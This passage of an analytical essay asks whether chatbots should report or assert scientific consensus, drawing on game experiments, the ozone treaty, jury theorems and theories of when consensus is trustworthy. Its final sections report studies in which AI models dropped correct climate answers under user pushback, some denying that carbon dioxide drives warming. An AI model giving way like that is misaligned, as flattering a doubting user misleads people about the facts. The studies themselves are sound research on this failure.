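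The players in these games all have the same uncertain information about the danger point, and they don't disagree about it. The results therefore show that a group can accept exactly the same science and still fail because the science is too vague to act on. They don't show that disagreement prevents cooperation. A chatbot that faithfully reported a wide range of estimates would leave its users in the same position as the groups that failed, which is a problem for a consensus rule. The chatbot might promote more cooperation by overstating the precision of the science, but then it would be misreporting the consensus.

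Fischbacher, Güth and Levati came closer to testing disagreement in *Crossing the Point of No Return* (2011). They put 384 students into groups of four and gave each player a number from 3 to 8. The target was the sum of the four numbers, so a group would reach it if everyone contributed their own number. In some sessions all four players had the same number and knew it, while in others the numbers varied and players saw only their own. When failure cost everyone half their earnings, groups with a common number succeeded more often. When failure cost only 9%, a common number made no difference, and by the last round hardly any group succeeded.

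Even here, the private numbers were parts of one true total, so a player with a 7 had no reason to think a player with a 4 was mistaken. A climate scientist and a sceptic do think each other mistaken. A direct test would give players conflicting beliefs about a single danger point and then settle the conflict in some groups.

Whether people know what others know also seems to matter. In Stangenberg and Xu's *You Know, So I Know!* (2025), letting players acquire private information about an uncertain target raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, and letting them see who had chosen to become informed raised it by another 11. People who read a newspaper's front page know that other readers have seen it too, but a chatbot answers each person in private, so its users may all learn the same fact without knowing that others have.

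False information can do more damage than imprecise information. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer simulation in which groups did no worse when members passed on imprecise information about the target, but did worse when some sources spread falsehoods about it, especially if those sources had many connections. A chatbot with millions of users resembles a well-connected source, although the simulation contained only simple agents that copied successful strategies.

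### The ozone treaty

Supporters of the cooperation argument often cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. Thirteen years later, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to stop using them by 2000.

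In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas gave much of the credit for the treaty to an *epistemic community*, his term for a network of experts who agree on what causes a problem and how to judge claims about it, and whose shared values lead them to favour similar policies. Here they were atmospheric scientists and officials who agreed with them, many in American agencies and the United Nations Environment Programme. The United States, where they had the most influence, pushed for a strong treaty, while Britain and France, whose governments were closer to their chemical manufacturers, resisted. Because these experts shared values as well as facts, the case can't show how much difference the shared facts made by themselves.

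The dates partly support his account. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers had not established its cause when governments signed the treaty in September 1987. The strongest evidence against CFCs came out two weeks later. Governments therefore acted on a serious and widely accepted risk before the science was settled.

Science then had a clearer effect on DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. On 4 March 1988 the company told three US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

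DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its position. It had supported international limits since 1986, and a worldwide rule would bind its competitors and create a market for substitutes that it was well placed to sell. But cheap substitutes were not readily available. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980 because customers had no reason to pay more, and Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) traces most of the technical progress to the years after the treaty. The prospect of selling substitutes helps explain why the company stopped resisting limits, but not why governments wanted them.

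Cass Sunstein, comparing the ozone and climate treaties in 2007, emphasised national interest. The US government had estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the United States would have gained even by acting alone. This is a good explanation, but it depends on accepted facts, because a government that doubted that CFCs destroyed ozone would not have counted those benefits.

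The comparison with climate change shows that accepted facts are not enough to make countries cooperate. The evidence that humans are warming the planet is stronger now than the evidence against CFCs was in 1987, yet governments have cooperated much less on warming. Fossil fuels power most of the world economy, while a few companies made nearly all the CFCs. The ozone treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg think a climate treaty needs similar penalties, because fear of an uncertain danger point will not deter countries by itself.

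### Corrected beliefs and unchanged attitudes

If citizens disagree about policy because they dispute the facts, correcting a false belief should change what they want from the government. Immigration is one way to test this, because Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants there are, and those who overestimate the most tend to be the most hostile to immigration. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments run over 11 years. The researchers told randomly selected respondents the true figure, typically that about 12% of people in the United States were born abroad.

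Respondents absorbed the figure, but their views on immigration did not consistently change. Sides reported on the political science site Good Authority that in one experiment, estimates fell by six points among people who saw the figure and by 11 among those the researchers explicitly corrected. A draft by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) gives results for four of the experiments, on a scale from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, people the researchers corrected averaged 3.74, against 3.51 for those who only guessed, so the correction seemed to make them more hostile. In 2008, people who read the true figure averaged 3.53, against 3.83 for those who did not, so reading it seemed to make them less hostile. When the team combined two experiments from 2010, the difference was 0.10, which could easily be chance.

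The researchers suggest that people may dislike immigration for other reasons and then guess a number to match. If so, their opinions never depended on the size of the immigrant population. Sides mentions another study in which a broader set of facts, including how well immigrants integrate, did increase support for immigration. However, *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* (Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave, 2026) found that correcting Americans' beliefs about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare had little effect, even though welfare use is closer to the reasons that opponents of immigration give.

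People can also accept a fact but require more certainty before they support acting on it. *Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans* (2024) describes an experiment with about 2,000 American voters. One question was how certain scientists would have to be that humans were the main cause of climate change before extensive government action was justified. The median Republican said about 75%. Some respondents read that climate scientists were more than 99% certain, but the Republicans among them did not support action more, and many set the required level of certainty higher.

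These results weaken the cooperation argument, but reading one sentence in a survey is a poor substitute for living with the same facts for years. People may also resist a correction because it feels like pressure. And the surveys measured opinions, not cooperation. Two legislators who disagree about immigration may still find it easier to negotiate a quota if they agree on how many people arrived last year. Facts also sometimes change opinions. Neuroscience News' *Facts Can Heal Divides, Not Just Deepen Them* describes an experiment with more than 1,000 Americans in which factual information narrowed the divide over gun control.

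### What wins an opponent's respect

Cooperation may depend more on respect than on agreement, and personal experience can win more respect than facts. In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) asked 251 Americans what would make them respect someone who disagreed with them on a moral issue. About 56% mentioned facts and 21% personal experience, but the team's tests found the reverse. In one study, a researcher posing as a passer-by talked about guns with 153 people in North Carolina and always took the opposite side. People treated the researcher with more respect when the researcher argued from personal experience than from facts.

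In another study, 1,897 participants rated their respect for an opponent at an average of 5.40 when the opponent described a personal experience, 5.05 when the opponent cited facts, and 4.70 when the opponent gave no reason. Facts still helped, and they worked as well as experience when a disagreement was not about morality. In the last of the 15 studies, a scientist describing research on immigration received slightly less respect than a layperson with a relevant experience, but people were just as willing to talk to the scientist.

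Respect makes it easier to start a negotiation, but a moving story can also mislead. The most effective stories described harm the speaker had suffered, and a parent who believes a vaccine made their child autistic has such a story. Listening to it may keep the parent and the doctor talking, but a health department cannot base its vaccination schedule on it.

Factual disputes can damage relationships in ways other disagreements do not. Research described in *The false and the furious* (Kiowa County Press) found that, outside close relationships, people wanted to avoid those they thought were mistaken, but not those who merely disagreed with them. This supports the cooperation argument, but it also suggests that telling people their opponents are wrong about the science could make them less willing to deal with those opponents.

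### When more science makes things worse

Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, thinks the cooperation argument is backwards. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argues that conflicts over values and interests come first, and that research intended to settle them often gives each side more evidence for its position. Nature is so complicated that people can find true facts to support almost any position. One person can study what warming will do to coral reefs, another can study what expensive energy would do to poor households, and both can reach correct conclusions.

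Sarewitz adds that scientific disciplines can bring values with them. An ecologist may see a genetically modified crop as a new organism loose in an ecosystem, while a plant geneticist sees a small, precise change to a familiar one. He argues that what people call scientific uncertainty is often such perspectives failing to fit together, so further research may increase it. People also decide how much science is enough according to the policy they want. He observes that American conservatives were more likely to call the science sufficient for building a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, and liberals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

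Sarewitz's main example is the 2000 US presidential election, which came down to who had won more votes in Florida. This was hard to settle, even though the question seemed simple, because the certified margin was 537 out of almost six million votes and machines had failed to record a valid choice on more than 175,000 ballots. An unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either candidate could have won, depending on which marks counted as a vote. The Supreme Court ended the dispute after 36 days, and most Americans accepted the new president without agreeing on the count. Sarewitz doubts that a panel of experts could have settled the dispute as quickly or with as much legitimacy.

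As with the town council's flood figure, people only had to accept the procedure. But a court could settle the election because the rules determine who becomes president, whereas no court can settle whether a river will flood. Accepting a procedure also requires some agreement on facts. After the 2020 election, judges rejected nearly all of the roughly 60 lawsuits challenging the result, but most Republicans kept telling pollsters that Joe Biden had not won legitimately. They valued fair elections as much as anyone did, and wrongly believed this one had been stolen.

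In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes disputes that facts can settle from those they cannot. He imagines about fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado may be coming. They all want to survive, so once they know where it is heading, they know whether to go down to the basement. He then imagines the same people deciding whether to allow abortion. They could learn everything about how an embryo develops and still disagree, because they have different views about what it is owed.

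Sarewitz is right about disputes like the one over abortion, and about many environmental disputes in which people want different things. But his claim that an environmental controversy exists "only because conflict over values and interests also exists" is too strong, because people who want the same thing can still disagree. Ann and Ben both want a dry town, and parents who refuse the measles vaccine because they fear autism want healthy children, as their doctors do.

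### Which disputes turn on facts

The cooperation argument holds when people want much the same outcome but disagree about how to achieve it. Even then, the facts have to be precise enough to show what to do, and they have to come from a source both sides trust. In the dispute over vaccines and autism, the main thing missing is trust in the researchers.

On climate change, *Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans* found that the two parties' supporters were much further apart on whether humans are the main cause than on how much certainty would justify action. Agreement about the cause would therefore remove a real obstacle, but people would still have to decide who should pay. On immigration, the same survey found that both parties' supporters knew fairly accurately how many immigrants there were but disagreed about how many there should be. A more accurate chatbot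 would do little to settle that dispute and even less to settle the one over abortion.

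## How good a guide to the truth is scientific consensus?

Agreement among experts is evidence for a claim only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, so the agreement of a thousand followers is no more evidence than the guru's word alone. Similarly, a parent who distrusts vaccine researchers will not be reassured to hear how many of them agree, because the researchers could all be repeating the same mistake.

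Hardly anyone can avoid relying on other people's judgement, though. *Second level evidence for future-proof science* points out that the evidence for a major scientific claim is too large and specialised for any one scientist to master in full. People therefore need to know when a whole field's judgement deserves trust.

### Counting independent voices

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how much a group's judgment improves with its size. His theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as the first and simplest of its kind, applies to a majority vote on a question with two possible answers. It assumes that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and that the judges err independently, so that one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely.

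Suppose there are 101 judges and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101, which is about 0.98.

Each term is the chance that exactly k judges are right, and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from the 101. On average about 61 judges are right, and the number rarely falls more than ten below that.

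| Independent judges | Chance of a correct majority if each is right 60% of the time | Chance if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Now suppose that only five of the 101 judges study the question. The rest each copy one of the five, so each of the five accounts for about 20 votes. An observer still counts 101 votes, but the chance of a correct majority has fallen from 98% to 68%. If all five agree, the vote is unanimous but still wrong about 12% of the time. That figure comes from a formula in Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, and assumes the two answers were equally likely to begin with.

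Near-unanimity can be a reason for suspicion. Independent judges who are each right 60% of the time will split roughly 60 to 40, and practically never 97 to 3. If 97% of a field agrees, either its members are individually much more reliable than that or something else has made their answers agree. A little dissent is normal, even among reliable judges. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two advisers are on each side in about 61% of cases.

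Real experts are never fully independent. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the members of many expert panels, like jurors, all see the same evidence. Adding members makes the panel more likely to read the evidence correctly, but it doesn't help if the evidence itself is misleading. If the evidence is misleading one time in ten, even a huge panel of careful readers will be right only about 90% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a basic tension between competence and independence in *Jury Theorems*. Scientists, for example, become competent by taking similar courses and reading the same papers, which makes their judgments less independent.

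### Why vetted agreement counts for more

Condorcet's judges only vote, whereas scientists also try to find each other's mistakes. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, bases her defence of science on this in *Why Trust Science?* (2019). She trusts a claim once it has survived criticism from many qualified people, through peer review, conferences and attempts to repeat the work. She does not think scientists are unusually honest or all follow one special method. In her view, criticism works best when the critics have different backgrounds, because people rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares.

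Her account explains why scientists can influence one another and still add to the evidence. Suppose a researcher tries to refute a colleague's result, fails and then accepts it. The researcher is not an independent judge in Condorcet's sense, but the failed attempt is a reason to believe the result. But outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone has tried to refute a result.

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Boaz Miller suggests asking what best explains researchers' agreement. They may agree because they know something, or because they were lucky, share a bias or want to present a united front. In 1956, leading American geneticists issued a report on atomic radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty.

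Miller argues that knowledge is likely to be the best explanation of a consensus that meets three conditions. Two of these are about shared standards and evidence. The first is that the researchers share standards of evidence and the basic terms of the theory. By contrast, delegates to a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo apparently agreed on a text only because each could read terms such as "family planning" in their own way. The second is that several kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and that the group is not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. If scientists see the same pattern through several types of microscope, the pattern is probably not caused by a fault in one of them.

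The remaining condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by both population studies and chemistry. It then turns out that tobacco companies helped pay for all the research. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

A consensus can meet these conditions to varying degrees, and a claim may be true even if the consensus behind it fails them. In that case the agreement adds nothing to the evidence, so anyone who wants to know whether the claim is true has to look at the evidence itself. A layperson may need to look at some of it even to judge whether the consensus meets the conditions, because it is hard to notice that a field is ignoring evidence without knowing what the evidence is.

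### A threshold for claims that will last

Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, has proposed a test that avoids this difficulty by looking only at the scientists. He calls a claim "future-proof" if it meets two criteria. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to state it without hedging and, if asked, to call it an established scientific fact. These scientists must also belong to a large, international community with a substantial diversity of perspectives. According to *What is future-proof science?*, no claim that met these criteria has ever been overturned.

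Vickers, in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?* (2023), gives "smoking causes cancer" as an example of a future-proof claim, and adds that such claims have to be worded narrowly. Researchers may revise their account of *how* smoking causes cancer without casting doubt on whether it does. He also stresses that a claim that passes the test is future-proof, but that one that fails may still last.

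The perfect record is less impressive than it sounds. Nobody surveyed scientists in 1890 about what they considered an established fact, so Vickers has to infer it. He excludes the most obvious counterexample, nineteenth-century physics, because the physicists were a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He openly says that he is free to require that much diversity. But few scientific communities would have met this requirement until recent decades, so there has been little time for anyone to overturn their conclusions.

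Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), built a survey that could be used to apply the test. In June 2023 they asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who replied, 93.2% agreed, so one of the most secure claims in medicine fell short of 95%. Physicists did not lower the figure, since 93.5% of them agreed.

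The phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" probably lowered agreement with the statement that a virus causes COVID-19. At Argentina's national research council only 78% agreed, but more than 99% did when the team tried a Spanish statement without the phrase. Some scientists may object to calling anything beyond doubt, and one participant said that lifestyle and other illnesses also cause COVID-19. Vickers and colleagues therefore recommend treating the result as a baseline. A climate claim that scored 93% on the same survey would be about as solid as the claim that a virus causes COVID-19. A law that required AI systems to assert whatever 95% of scientists accept would give a lot of power to whoever worded the questions.

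The survey also helps put petitions in proportion. The world has at least 10 million scientists, if the word is used loosely, so a petition signed by 1,000 dissenters is compatible with 99.99% agreement. The network has since grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 researchers, but in January 2025 its organisers were still looking for permanent funding, according to Linköping University (2025).

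### Three apparent failures

People who distrust consensus often mention continental drift. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most American geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when studies of the ocean floor showed that new crust was forming there and spreading outwards. But Vickers and colleagues note that from the 1930s to the 1950s, South African scientists were more open to drift than those in the United States, Britain and Australia, who tended to dismiss it. In her 1999 history of the episode, Oreskes found that Americans objected partly to Wegener's method, because they thought he had started from a theory and then collected facts to fit it.

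The rejection of drift therefore fails Miller's conditions on shared standards and diversity. It also fails Vickers's test, which requires international agreement, because only a regional majority agreed. Some of the opposition was also exaggerated. The American geologist Arthur Mirsky admitted sounding more hardline than he was to needle the other side. The later consensus that continents move has held up well. Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* points out that scientists reached it before they had instruments to detect the movement directly, and that the instruments then confirmed it.

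The consensus on stomach ulcers was a more serious failure. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused them. In the early 1980s the Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that the cause was a bacterium. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it, developed an inflamed stomach and took antibiotics. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Miller gives several reasons why the mistake lasted. An influential paper from 1954 seemed to refute the bacterial theory, and physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies also had little interest in a theory that would replace years of antacids with a single course of antibiotics. These pressures had little to do with one another but all favoured the same wrong answer, so even a varied group can share a mistake.

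By Miller's standard, the agreement that acid caused ulcers was not based on knowledge, because doctors overlooked evidence against it. Pathologists had reported bacteria in the stomach since the nineteenth century, and many ulcer patients had normal levels of acid. It is less clear whether the agreement would have passed Vickers's test. The community was large and international, but nobody asked its members whether they considered the cause an established fact, and many might have hedged, since textbooks also mentioned stress and heredity. It was a scientific consensus in the ordinary sense, and it was wrong. If chatbots had existed in 1980, an assertion rule would have required them to repeat the mistake to patients.

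On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It believed the virus spread mainly in droplets that soon fell to the ground. Earlier that month, one person at a choir practice in Washington State had apparently infected as many as 52 of the 60 others there, which is hard to explain by droplets alone. In July, 239 scientists backed an open letter urging health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO changed its guidance in stages, and its website did not plainly call the virus airborne until December 2021.

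The WHO's claim that COVID-19 was not airborne was an official position, not a consensus. Specialists used the word "airborne" differently. Infection-control doctors tended to reserve it for diseases such as measles that spread over long distances, while physicists used it for anything people inhale from particles floating in the air. The WHO relied much more on the doctors than on the physicists. The 239 people who signed a petition disputing its claim included many of the leading specialists in a small field, so their number means much more than it would if they came from all of science. A chatbot that treated official positions as the consensus would have been wrong about airborne spread for months.

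### Dissent and herding

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against silencing dissenters in *On Liberty* (1859). If the silenced opinion is true, everyone else loses the chance to correct a mistake. If it is partly true, they lose the part that is true. If it is false, they may forget why the accepted view is right, because they never have to defend it. Mill thought that even the best-supported beliefs had no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Even so, he expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as knowledge improved. His argument is strong against a prohibition rule but hardly applies to a reporting rule, which leaves people free to argue with the consensus once they have heard it.

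In *Social Empiricism* (2001), the philosopher Miriam Solomon treats dissent as the normal condition of science. She thinks researchers should divide their efforts between two theories if each explains something the other cannot, and that consensus is justified only when one theory has all the successes. Solomon argues that scientists have often settled on a theory before that point because ambition, ideology or a taste for simplicity happened to lead them to the same choice.

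Oreskes objects in her reply, *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, that arguably no theory has ever met this standard, including plate tectonics, which Solomon uses as a model. That seems right, since most successful theories leave something unexplained. Oreskes also complains that Solomon ignores how people have used dissent as a political tool, for example to cast doubt on the link between tobacco and cancer.

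In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín accept that such dissent can do harm by confusing the public and delaying good policies. But they argue that nobody has found a reliable way to tell harmful dissent from useful dissent. Bad faith is hard to prove, and a critic with industry funding may still be right. They also think that attacks on dissenters can reduce trust in scientists, and that lack of trust was the main problem to begin with. A prohibition rule would require an AI system to automatically tell the two kinds of dissent apart in millions of conversations, although philosophers cannot agree on how to do it in a single case.

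An essay in Skeptic makes a different complaint, that researchers tend to adopt views because their peers hold them. Its opening example is the claim that four out of five dentists recommend sugarless gum. The dentists went to similar lectures and talk to one another, and many may recommend the gum only because they have heard that other dentists do. A dentist who has doubts may keep quiet for fear of ridicule. Journals can make this worse if they prefer results that fit the accepted view.

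The essay also explains why having many studies may not help. Dozens have linked diet drinks to poor health, but people may switch to diet drinks *because* they have gained weight or developed diabetes. If every study has this flaw, adding more like them will not correct it. And a survey that records only yes or no does not distinguish a scientist who is 51% sure from one who is certain.

These are good reasons to ask how a consensus formed, but they do not show that any particular consensus is wrong. One way to check for herding is to have an outsider who expects the opposite result repeat the work. Richard Muller, an American physicist who doubted the standard temperature records, started a project to recalculate them, partly funded by a foundation run by the oil and chemicals billionaire Charles Koch. In 2012 Muller announced that the earlier estimates of warming had been right and that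 humans were almost entirely the cause. Scientists also have a reason to challenge a consensus if they have the evidence, as Marshall and Warren's Nobel Prize shows. Skeptic's essayist thinks the consensus on evolution is almost surely right, but says people should accept evolution because of the evidence, not the consensus.

### The cost of waiting

Even a reliable consensus usually arrives late. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which refuses to hear rumours about a defendant even though some rumours are true. Scientists have similarly strict rules about what counts as evidence, which let people with different biases agree on the result but make the process slow. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm because of carbon dioxide from human activity, but scientists took about another eighty years to reach something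 like a consensus.

Some of that delay was justified. Physicists had serious objections to Arrhenius's calculation that they did not resolve until the mid-twentieth century, and continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in the air began only in 1958, so anyone who was certain in 1900 was right partly by luck.

In other cases the evidence existed but nobody had combined it. For decades, many doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and some still did in the late 1980s. In 2005, Ruth Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the research and found that by 1970 it already pointed to a higher risk of sudden infant death for babies who slept this way. They estimated that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

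Planned Obsolescence still defends the slow rules, arguing that governments free to ignore them would be more likely to ban vaccines than to act wisely on early warnings. That fear is reasonable for governments, but an AI system answering a question can tell the user that the evidence looks strong and that specialists have not yet agreed. An evidence rule would encourage this. An assertion rule would be harmless if there were no consensus yet, but it would make the system repeat an old consensus that the evidence no longer supported, as with ulcers. This will matter more if AI systems start finding results well before experts can agree on them.

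### Which climate and vaccine claims pass

| Claim | Miller's conditions | Vickers's test |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have caused most of the recent warming | Passes | Very probably passes |
| Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by exactly 3°C | Fails | Fails |
| The measles vaccine does not cause autism | Passes | Probably passes, but needs a survey |
| Every adult should have a regular COVID booster | Fails | Fails |

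Several kinds of evidence show that humans are causing the warming. The lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere above it has cooled, which greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not. The chemical signature of the extra carbon in the air also matches that of fossil fuels. The researchers come from many countries, and Vickers cites climate science as an example of a diverse enough community. These researchers have included scientists at Exxon, whose forecasts from 1977 onwards were about as accurate as those of academics. In the 2021 survey of Earth scientists, climate experts agreed almost unanimously that humans are causing the warming, although the survey did not ask whether they would call this an established fact.

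Scientists are much less certain about the exact *climate sensitivity*, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. But the IPCC also called it virtually certain that sensitivity is above 1.5°C, so a more cautious claim could pass even though the exact one fails.

The evidence that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism comes from studies with different weaknesses. A Danish study followed more than 650,000 children and found no more autism among those who had the vaccine. An American study found no added risk even among children whose older siblings were autistic. In the Japanese city of Yokohama, autism diagnoses kept rising after doctors stopped giving the combined vaccine. SafeMinds, a group that believed vaccines could cause autism, helped fund an experiment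 on infant monkeys, which found no sign of autism-like behaviour or brain changes in the vaccinated ones. Nobody seems to have surveyed a large number of specialists on the claim in Vickers's terms.

The evidence against a link to autism is weaker for some other vaccines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) was therefore right to label the claim that vaccines cause autism "no evidence" and the claim that they contain microchips "false".

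Experts who accept the same data still disagree about booster schedules. In September 2021, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 16 to 2 against offering COVID boosters to everyone aged 16 and over, then unanimously for offering them to people over 65 and others at high risk. In autumn 2025 the American Academy of Family Physicians recommended a COVID vaccine for all adults, while Britain's health service offered one mainly to people aged 75 and over and those with weakened immune systems. A schedule depends on how fast protection fades, but also on what the doses cost and how much benefit makes another injection worthwhile. A chatbot could explain both recommendations, but it could not report a consensus on who should be vaccinated.

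## What do AI systems now say about climate, vaccines and evolution?

Most chatbots already give the consensus answer to plain questions about settled science. In *Consensus machines* (2025), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather argues that this follows from how developers build them. Pretraining favours common answers, post-training narrows the possible replies to one that people like, and retrieval pulls that reply towards the pages it finds. On climate change all three tend to favour the mainstream view, and Hausfather writes that "you have to actively try" to get a model to cast doubt on it.

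Hausfather contrasts chatbots with search engines, where a person who distrusts vaccines can scroll until a result agrees with them. A chatbot normally gives one answer. He hopes that this could restore some of the common ground people had when many of them watched the same evening news.

The "consensus" in his argument is a pattern in text, which he says is not a vote of experts. The pattern matches expert opinion on climate change because scientists, reference works and major newspapers have written a great deal about it and mostly agree. If he is right about the mechanism, models should do worse in languages with less text and on questions whose answers few people have written down. Their answers should also depend on what the user says, because a model predicts its reply from text that includes the user's words.

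### Right answers that do not survive disagreement

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London (UCL) published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which tested up to 33 leading models. The best models answered 88 to 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Geographical's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026) reports that climate scientists judged the models' longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work.

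The models scored lower on tasks that went beyond repeating known facts. When researchers asked whether pieces of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim, even the strongest systems were right only 71 to 77% of the time. The researchers also asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects, and checked the answers against the En-ROADS climate simulator. The models averaged 33.8%, when guessing would have scored 33.3%. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that they did relatively well on the effects of single policies. Someone who gets a good explanation of the greenhouse effect and then asks which policies to combine could not easily tell that the second answer was close to a guess.

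Five of the models also answered questions in 13 languages. They averaged 88.6% in English and about the same in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. They were wrong nearly twice as often in Swahili as in English. Many Kenyans speak both languages, so the facts they get from a chatbot may depend on which one they type in.

In a test of 15 models, researchers disputed answers the models had got right, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and inventing evidence. Every model changed some correct answers, and some denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of the warming. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) puts accuracy on neutral questions at 90%, which implies 55 to 59% under pressure. About eight in ten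 of the changed answers switched at the first sign of disagreement.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that chatbots will supply a shared baseline. People who accept the science can ask about carbon dioxide and get the right answer, but someone who says they doubt it has a fair chance of getting a different one. The baseline can't be shared unless those doubters accept it too. Leona Verdadero, who led the report for UNESCO, wants AI to be a dependable "gatekeeper of the established facts", according to TechCentral.ie. That is close to an assertion rule, and on these results no current model would satisfy one for long in an argument.

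### Three models that pushed back

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for the same kind of retreat and did not find it. Cheon, a computer scientist at Sejong University, collected 135,000 responses on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, three models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Some questions concerned a settled fact, such as whether humans are the dominant cause of warming since 1950. In others, the user asserted a popular myth that the model should correct. Cheon kept each question the same but varied whether users said nothing about their own attitude or expressed concern, mild scepticism or strong scepticism.

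An AI grader scored the answers from 0 to 3 and found almost no change, so Cheon counted phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged, or presented two sides as balanced. When a user expressed strong scepticism about climate change, Llama's rate of assertive phrases nearly tripled. Qwen's rose by less than half as much and its tone softened, while Mistral's hardly changed. None of the three shifted to false balance. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and rated the one given to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs. This is a modest effect, since 50% would mean no difference.

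Cheon used a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. It was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral, where chance would be 50%. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady mainly because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt. Cheon also tested whether this internal activity caused Llama's answers, but the results were inconclusive.

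A model that was steady on one subject was not always steady on another. Llama became slightly less assertive in correcting vaccine myths when users were sceptical about vaccines, but Qwen did not. On evolution, Llama's statements of fact hardly changed for sceptical users, and Qwen corrected sceptics more assertively than it did on climate. Evolution has been tested less than the other two subjects, and these results come from small models, so they are weak evidence of what ChatGPT or Gemini would tell a creationist.

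### Why the results differ

In Cheon's main test, the user expressed doubt while asking the question, before the model had given an answer it could abandon. The UNESCO and UCL researchers waited for a correct answer and then disputed it. They also recorded whether the final answer was right, whereas Cheon mostly counted phrases, and a model can use more assertive phrases without becoming more accurate. The studies also tested different models, but this makes the gap harder to explain, since there is little reason to expect small models from 2024 or earlier to hold out better than leading ones.

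In Cheon's follow-up, users kept up the pressure for five turns and ended with conspiracy theories. Llama's statements of climate facts weakened, some from fully to barely assertive, even as its corrections of myths grew firmer. Qwen became less assertive overall. The follow-up used few questions, but its results point in the same direction as UNESCO's, which reduces the conflict between the two.

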